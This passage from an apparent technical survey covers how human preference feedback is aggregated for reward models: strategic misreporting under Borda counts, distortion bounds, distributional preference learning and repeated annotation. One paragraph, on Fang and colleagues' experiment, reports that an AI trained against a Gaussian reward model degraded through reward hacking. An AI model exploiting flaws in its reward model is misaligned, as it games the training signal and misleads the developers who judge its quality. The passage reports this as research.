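### The incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose three annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, A second and C third. Each answer gets two points for a first place and one for a second. The two supporters of B can make B win instead of A by falsely ranking A last.

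| Reports from B's supporters | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest: B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Strategic: B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

In a comparison task, annotators would do this by picking C whenever they saw it next to A, without ever having to lie about whether they prefer A or B.

The same rankings could also be sincere. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses this pattern, with colours as the candidates, to show that the Borda count can pass over a majority's first choice. In that example, the two voters really do like the majority's favourite least. A developer could not tell sincere dislike from a tactic by looking at the comparisons, so a single score can also hide strategy.

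Annotators would find this harder in practice than in the example, because they see only some of the pairs and would need to guess which answer was the main rival to their favourite. One person's labels also have little influence in a large pooled dataset. Still, in *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested rankings of AI models on public comparison data and found that Bradley-Terry rankings share the Borda count's vulnerability to strategic votes.

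Methods designed for annotators with different preferences may also be vulnerable to strategic feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses two such methods and proves that neither is strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can sometimes benefit from misreporting their preferences. In the worst case for one of them, a single annotator can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. That method models each annotator separately, so this finding does not carry over directly to ordinary pooled RLHF.

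Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method (one that removes the incentive to lie entirely) can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare. As a compromise, they estimate each annotator's preferences separately and take a median, which one extreme report cannot move far. Under extra assumptions, annotators then have little to gain from lying.

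*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies two strategyproof approaches in a model where each person reports their preferences to the developer. One holds a separate vote on every choice the AI will face. The other picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. Voting removes the benefit of exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it would not help a minority with a lot at stake either.

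### The case for and against Borda

Critics of the Borda count have tried to measure how much welfare it can lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and each annotator chooses according to their own BTL model, where a parameter β sets how reliably they pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99% of the time.

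If each annotator gives only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for some population. At β = 5 this bound is roughly 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only 40% of the achievable average utility. Nash learning from human feedback matches the bound. Instead of giving each answer a single score, it looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. The Borda count's worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large. Adding RLHF's usual limit on drifting from the starting model can make distortion grow exponentially in β, but Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

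These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. Shirali and colleagues offer some evidence from real opinions. They took a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle, and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning valued each response. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was no group's favourite. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value. A modest change in how often each option appeared as an alternative also changed the Borda winner. But predicting one's own car purchase is quite different from choosing between chatbot answers, and the estimated values depend on an assumed model of choice.

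The main argument for Borda is that it is robust to noise. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit, on an algorithm to decide which organisation should receive a food donation. They collected about 100 comparisons from each stakeholder, used them to predict that person's ranking of the possible recipients, and combined the predictions with a voting rule. The predictions were right for about 90% of pairs, so they wanted a rule whose output would hold up despite the errors.

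They prove that the Borda count is such a rule. If two options' Borda counts differ enough under people's true preferences, prediction errors become exponentially less likely to reverse their order as the number of voters grows. They also construct a case in which any rule that always follows consistent majority preferences, including Copeland, is likely to reverse a pair despite clear margins. Replacing Borda with Copeland could therefore fix the example from Proposition 3.3 but make the ranking more sensitive to noise.

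This result shows that noise rarely changes the Borda ranking, but not that the Borda ranking is the right one to aim for. It also depends on errors being random and independent across voters, so it offers little protection against mistakes that many annotators share. Kahng and colleagues knew whose preferences they were combining because they built a separate model for each stakeholder. A developer who pools anonymous comparisons would get Borda's resistance to noise but couldn't check whether a 60–40 split was noise.

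## Detecting hidden context and finding its source

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with distributional preference learning (DPL), which trains a reward model to give each answer a distribution of scores. The distribution should cover the values the answer takes as the hidden context z varies, so it should be narrow for an answer that everybody values about equally and wide for one that people either love or hate. In his 2023 talk, Hadfield-Menell described detecting hidden context as "kind of the main utility" of the method, since a wide distribution gives developers a reason to examine their data more carefully.

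### A distribution for each answer

In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ̂ and a standard deviation σ̂ for each answer, which together define a normal distribution. For a comparison of a with b, let d be the mean of a minus the mean of b, and let s be the square root of the sum of their variances. If the annotator prefers a, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

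Here Φ(d/s) is the probability that a random draw from a's distribution exceeds a random draw from b's. If σ̂ were 1 for every answer, this would be the Thurstone-Mosteller model of noisy judgement. DPL lets the spread, σ̂, differ between answers.

The model can learn an answer's spread because a wider distribution makes the answer's results against all its rivals less predictable. Suppose a rival has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 2 points lower than the answer's. The answer wins 92% of the time if its own standard deviation is 1, but only 74% of the time if it is 3. The larger standard deviation also makes the answer win more often against rivals with higher means.

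The categorical version uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and the network assigns a probability to each. Its loss again depends on the probability that a score drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the other, with ties counting as half. This version can represent a divided audience as two separate peaks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, criticize the mean-and-variance version because its normal distribution always has one peak.

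To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow r² from regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb E[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}$$

r² is the variance of the mean scores across answers, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within an answer. An r² near 1 means the answers themselves account for nearly all the variation in scores. The paper attributes the rest, 1 − r², to hidden context. Unlike uncertainty due to a small dataset, this spread would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

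A developer can also use the distributions for risk-averse scoring, which replaces the mean with a low quantile. The paper uses the 0.01-quantile, which for a normal distribution is about μ̂ − 2.33σ̂. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 then scores about −2.7, below an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores about −0.2.

A synthetic test used numbers from 0 to 1 as the alternatives. Numbers below 0.8 were worth their own value, while those from 0.8 upwards were worth either twice their value or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. The average worth therefore rose steadily, but a standard model's scores dropped sharply at 0.8, in line with the Borda count. Both versions of DPL gave wide distributions above 0.8, where the hidden variable mattered.

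### The helpful-and-harmless experiment

The main test, from 2023, used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Starting from Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, the researchers trained reward models on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, or both together with no record of which objective each comparison was based on.

| Version of DPL | r², helpful data | r², harmless data | r², combined data |
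| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean-and-variance | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Categorical | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the objectives lowered r² in both versions, as expected. But no particular value of r² indicates a mixture. The mean-and-variance version gave 0.53 for the combined data, and the categorical version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone. A developer with only the mixed dataset would have nothing to compare its r² with.

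The researchers then took 187 pairs of answers from ChatGPT and Claude, each with one safe and one harmful answer to the same request, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful one. They also measured how often the reward models picked the more helpful answer in ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Reward model | Training data | Helpfulness accuracy | Prefers harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
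| Standard | Helpful | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Standard | Harmless | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Standard | Combined | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Combined | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Categorical DPL | Combined | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Combined | 66.2% | 13.4% |

Both DPL models did worse than the standard combined model when responses were scored by the mean of their predicted distributions. The improvement came from risk-averse scoring, which works here because a harmful answer to a harmful request tends to do well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, and so gets a wide distribution. The gain over the standard model was nine pairs out of 187 with the mean-and-variance version and 22 with the categorical version, which lost two percentage points in helpfulness accuracy.

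The hidden context in this experiment was partly artificial. In the original dataset, most prompts in the helpfulness half were innocent and most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could infer the objective from the prompt. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same objective as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, which the paper describes as similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their annotators. The experiment shows that DPL can detect a strong conflict between objectives when the prompt doesn't reveal which one applies, but it doesn't show how much conflict the original dataset contained.

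The experiment also tested only reward models. Training a chatbot against the risk-averse scores would have been a harder test than scoring a fixed set of answers, because a chatbot in training can find new answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Where the distributions can mislead

Risk-averse scoring would not have helped the students in the Pell Grant example. With the illustrative values used earlier, the answer that mentions the grant has a 0.01-quantile of −1, while the answer that omits it is worth 0 to everyone. Even if DPL recovered these values perfectly, risk-averse scoring would prefer the answer that omits the grant. Scoring by a low quantile protects people whom an answer might hurt, but it doesn't count how much the answer might benefit others.

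The impossibility result in Theorem 3.4 also applies to DPL. In both of the theorem's worlds, A and B each win half their comparisons, so the mean-and-variance loss is lowest when the two answers have the same mean, whatever their spreads. DPL would therefore rank them equally in both worlds.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, doesn't change the predicted preferences. A standard deviation of 2 therefore can't be interpreted by itself. These changes don't affect r² or the order of the risk-averse scores. However, Fang and colleagues found that the means and standard deviations in an ordinary Gaussian model were strongly correlated, which makes it hard to separate how good an answer is from how much people disagree about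 it.

Another problem is that DPL's loss draws the two answers' scores independently, although the same person, with the same hidden context, judges both. Suppose the answers are two steak recipes, the second slightly clearer. Half of the annotators eat meat and score the recipes 10 and 11, while the other half are vegetarians and score them 0 and 1. Everybody prefers the second recipe. But if DPL had the correct distributions, it would predict that the second recipe wins only 75% of the time, because a quarter of its draws compare a vegetarian's score for the second recipe with a meat eater's score for the first. To fit the unanimous data, training has to distort the distributions, for example by narrowing them, which would make the recipes look less divisive than they are.

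In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) object that DPL averages over z separately for each option, which discards information about who holds which preference. Suppose an AI acts in several steps, and outcomes A and B both benefit one group while outcome C benefits another group of the same size. All three outcomes then have the same distribution of scores, so DPL can't distinguish a plan that combines A and B, which benefits only one group, from a plan that combines B and C, which benefits both.

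They say this is not an issue for a chatbot's single answers, because an answer's risk depends only on its own distribution. That is true if the distribution is right, but the steak recipes show that independent draws can produce the wrong distribution even for a single answer. Their alternative learns a set of complete reward functions, each intended to fit a consistent group of annotators. On the helpful-and-harmless test, it preferred the harmful answer in 17.6% of pairs without risk-averse scoring, and in 15.0% when they scored answers by the 10th percentile across the set.

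Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when DPL estimates the true distributions accurately. Even an accurate distribution isn't enough to identify the source of the spread, because careless annotators, opposed values and mixed instructions can all make the distribution equally wide.

### Tests on real disagreement

Zhang and colleagues tested DPL's loss on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets whose disagreements they had sorted by cause. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and evaluated each on 500 held-out pairs. One measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher disagreement score to a randomly chosen pair on which annotators strongly disagreed than to a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed, so guessing gives 0.5.

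| Reward model | Preference accuracy, MultiPref | Detecting disagreement, MultiPref | Preference accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detecting disagreement, HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| DPL's mean-and-variance loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Revised mean-and-variance loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

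DPL detected disagreement slightly better than chance but was much worse at predicting which answer people preferred. The revised loss restored the lost accuracy. It uses ties and how strong each preference was, and it allows one person's scores for two answers to be correlated. The best detector learned from individual ratings of each answer, which contain information that comparisons lack, but at 0.648 it is still only a rough guide.

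A rough guide can still help people find a source of hidden context. Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how much people would probably disagree about the answers. They then read the 50 highest-ranked prompts and worked out why they were divisive. For 21 of them, some AI models complied and others refused, and eight were too vague to have one correct reading.

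Fang and colleagues tested the effect of training an AI against such a reward model. Their ordinary Gaussian model, essentially the mean-and-variance version of DPL, was about as accurate as Bradley-Terry. But the quality of an AI trained against it, which they measured with a larger reward model rather than human ratings, soon declined. They attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which the AI exploits flaws in the reward model used to train it.

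One proposal is to add two labels to each answer, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at −1 and +1, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The labels therefore set the scale of the scores, which comparisons alone don't determine. A model trained on MultiPref with these labels picked the better answer in 78% to 82% of cases on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 73% for the ordinary Gaussian model. It also continued to work well during training of the AI.

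Some of that gain may come simply from having more information about quality. The labels came from other AI models, and the researchers derived them from a single score per answer, so the labels contain no direct evidence of disagreement between people.

Wang and colleagues use a reward model whose score distributions can have more than one peak. The model refines random noise into a score, and repeating this many times produces a distribution that can take any shape. They report that the distributions had more peaks when human annotators disagreed more. Two peaks suggest that people fall into two groups, which a variance alone can't show. However, when the model is trained only on comparisons, it needs artificial target scores set a fixed distance apart, so the shape is weaker evidence of what people think.

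### Asking the same person twice

A developer can learn more about the source of disagreement by changing how it collects feedback. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) model an annotator who may prefer answer A, prefer answer B, or have no strict preference, in which case a forced choice is a coin toss. They prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the average preference between the two answers. Asking the same annotators again also reveals persistent disagreement, and an option to abstain reveals how often people have no strict preference.

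Persistent disagreement here has an exact meaning. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and average each annotator's choices over many hypothetical repeats of the question. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of these averages across annotators. It satisfies

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where the first term is how often two different annotators disagree and the second is how often one annotator gives two different answers.

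In the earlier case, where A wins 60% of comparisons, two different annotators disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, whatever the reason for the split.

| Situation | Two annotators disagree | One annotator contradicts themselves | Abstentions, if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone slightly prefers A but judges noisily | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
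| Each time, an annotator has an 80% chance of seeing no difference and a 20% chance of preferring A | 48% | 48% | 80% |

Repeating a comparison with the same annotators distinguishes a divided population from a noisy one. It doesn't distinguish noise from indifference, so an option to abstain is useful too. A developer might keep the majority's choice if the answers are noisy, personalise if the population is divided, and ask a better question if annotators are indifferent.

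In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 forced choices per question and up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 responses with an option to abstain. Only the combination of all three reliably identified the right course of action. Real datasets rarely have more than a few labels per question. The general guarantee requires far more data than the simulations used, about 9,000 repeated pairs for 95% reliability on one question of the kind they simulated. But the formula holds for each question and therefore on average across questions, so a developer could repeat many different questions once each to estimate how much of the disagreement in the whole dataset is persistent.

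The method assumes that an annotator's two judgements are independent after accounting for their stable views. Someone who remembers their first choice may repeat it to be consistent, which would make noise look like firm disagreement. Spacing out the repeats would help. The method also needs repeated ratings of the same output by the same person, which Ghafouri and colleagues note are rare in widely used RLHF datasets.

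When repeats do reveal persistent disagreement, the developer can try to model it. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable for each user and give it to the reward model as an input. The model can then account for part of z and score the same answer differently for different people.

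Abstentions also need interpretation, because they combine ties, refusals to judge, and cases where the annotator can't compare two answers. Accepting several answers is different from abstaining, since someone who accepts two answers may still prefer one of them. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, people accepted more than one of the three answers in 70% of judgements, and at least two answers were unanimously accepted on 21% of prompts. These figures don't predict how often people would abstain. With only 20 participants, the study also can't show how often annotators in general would accept several answers.

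### Why objectives need their own labels

Repeating a comparison with the same annotator can't identify mixed objectives. In the earlier example, A always wins on helpfulness, B always wins on harmlessness, and 60% of the instructions ask about helpfulness. An annotator who gets the same instruction both times never changes their answer, so the data look like firm disagreement. If the developer draws a new instruction each time, the annotator changes their answer 48% of the time, and the data look like noise. Because the result depends on how the developer ran the repeats, the only safe course is to record the instruction with every label.

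Recording the hidden context also lets developers train better reward models. In the helpful-and-harmless experiment, the standard model trained only on helpfulness and the one trained only on harmlessness each outperformed every DPL model at its own task. A developer with both could use the harmlessness model to screen out harmful answers and the helpfulness model to choose among the rest, but would still have to decide how strict the screen should be.

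Wang and colleagues show how this can work with many objectives. They train one of their models on 569,000 examples with separate ratings for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, coherence and instruction following. Most datasets rate only some of these, so they ignore the missing ratings during training instead of guessing them. For their main tests, they then average the attributes into one score, which merges the objectives again but by a rule that a developer can see and change.

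A recorded instruction still doesn't show how the annotator understood it. Saravanan and colleagues point out that annotators can persistently disagree because they interpret the task differently, as with the private definitions of "helpful" discussed earlier, or because they have different values.
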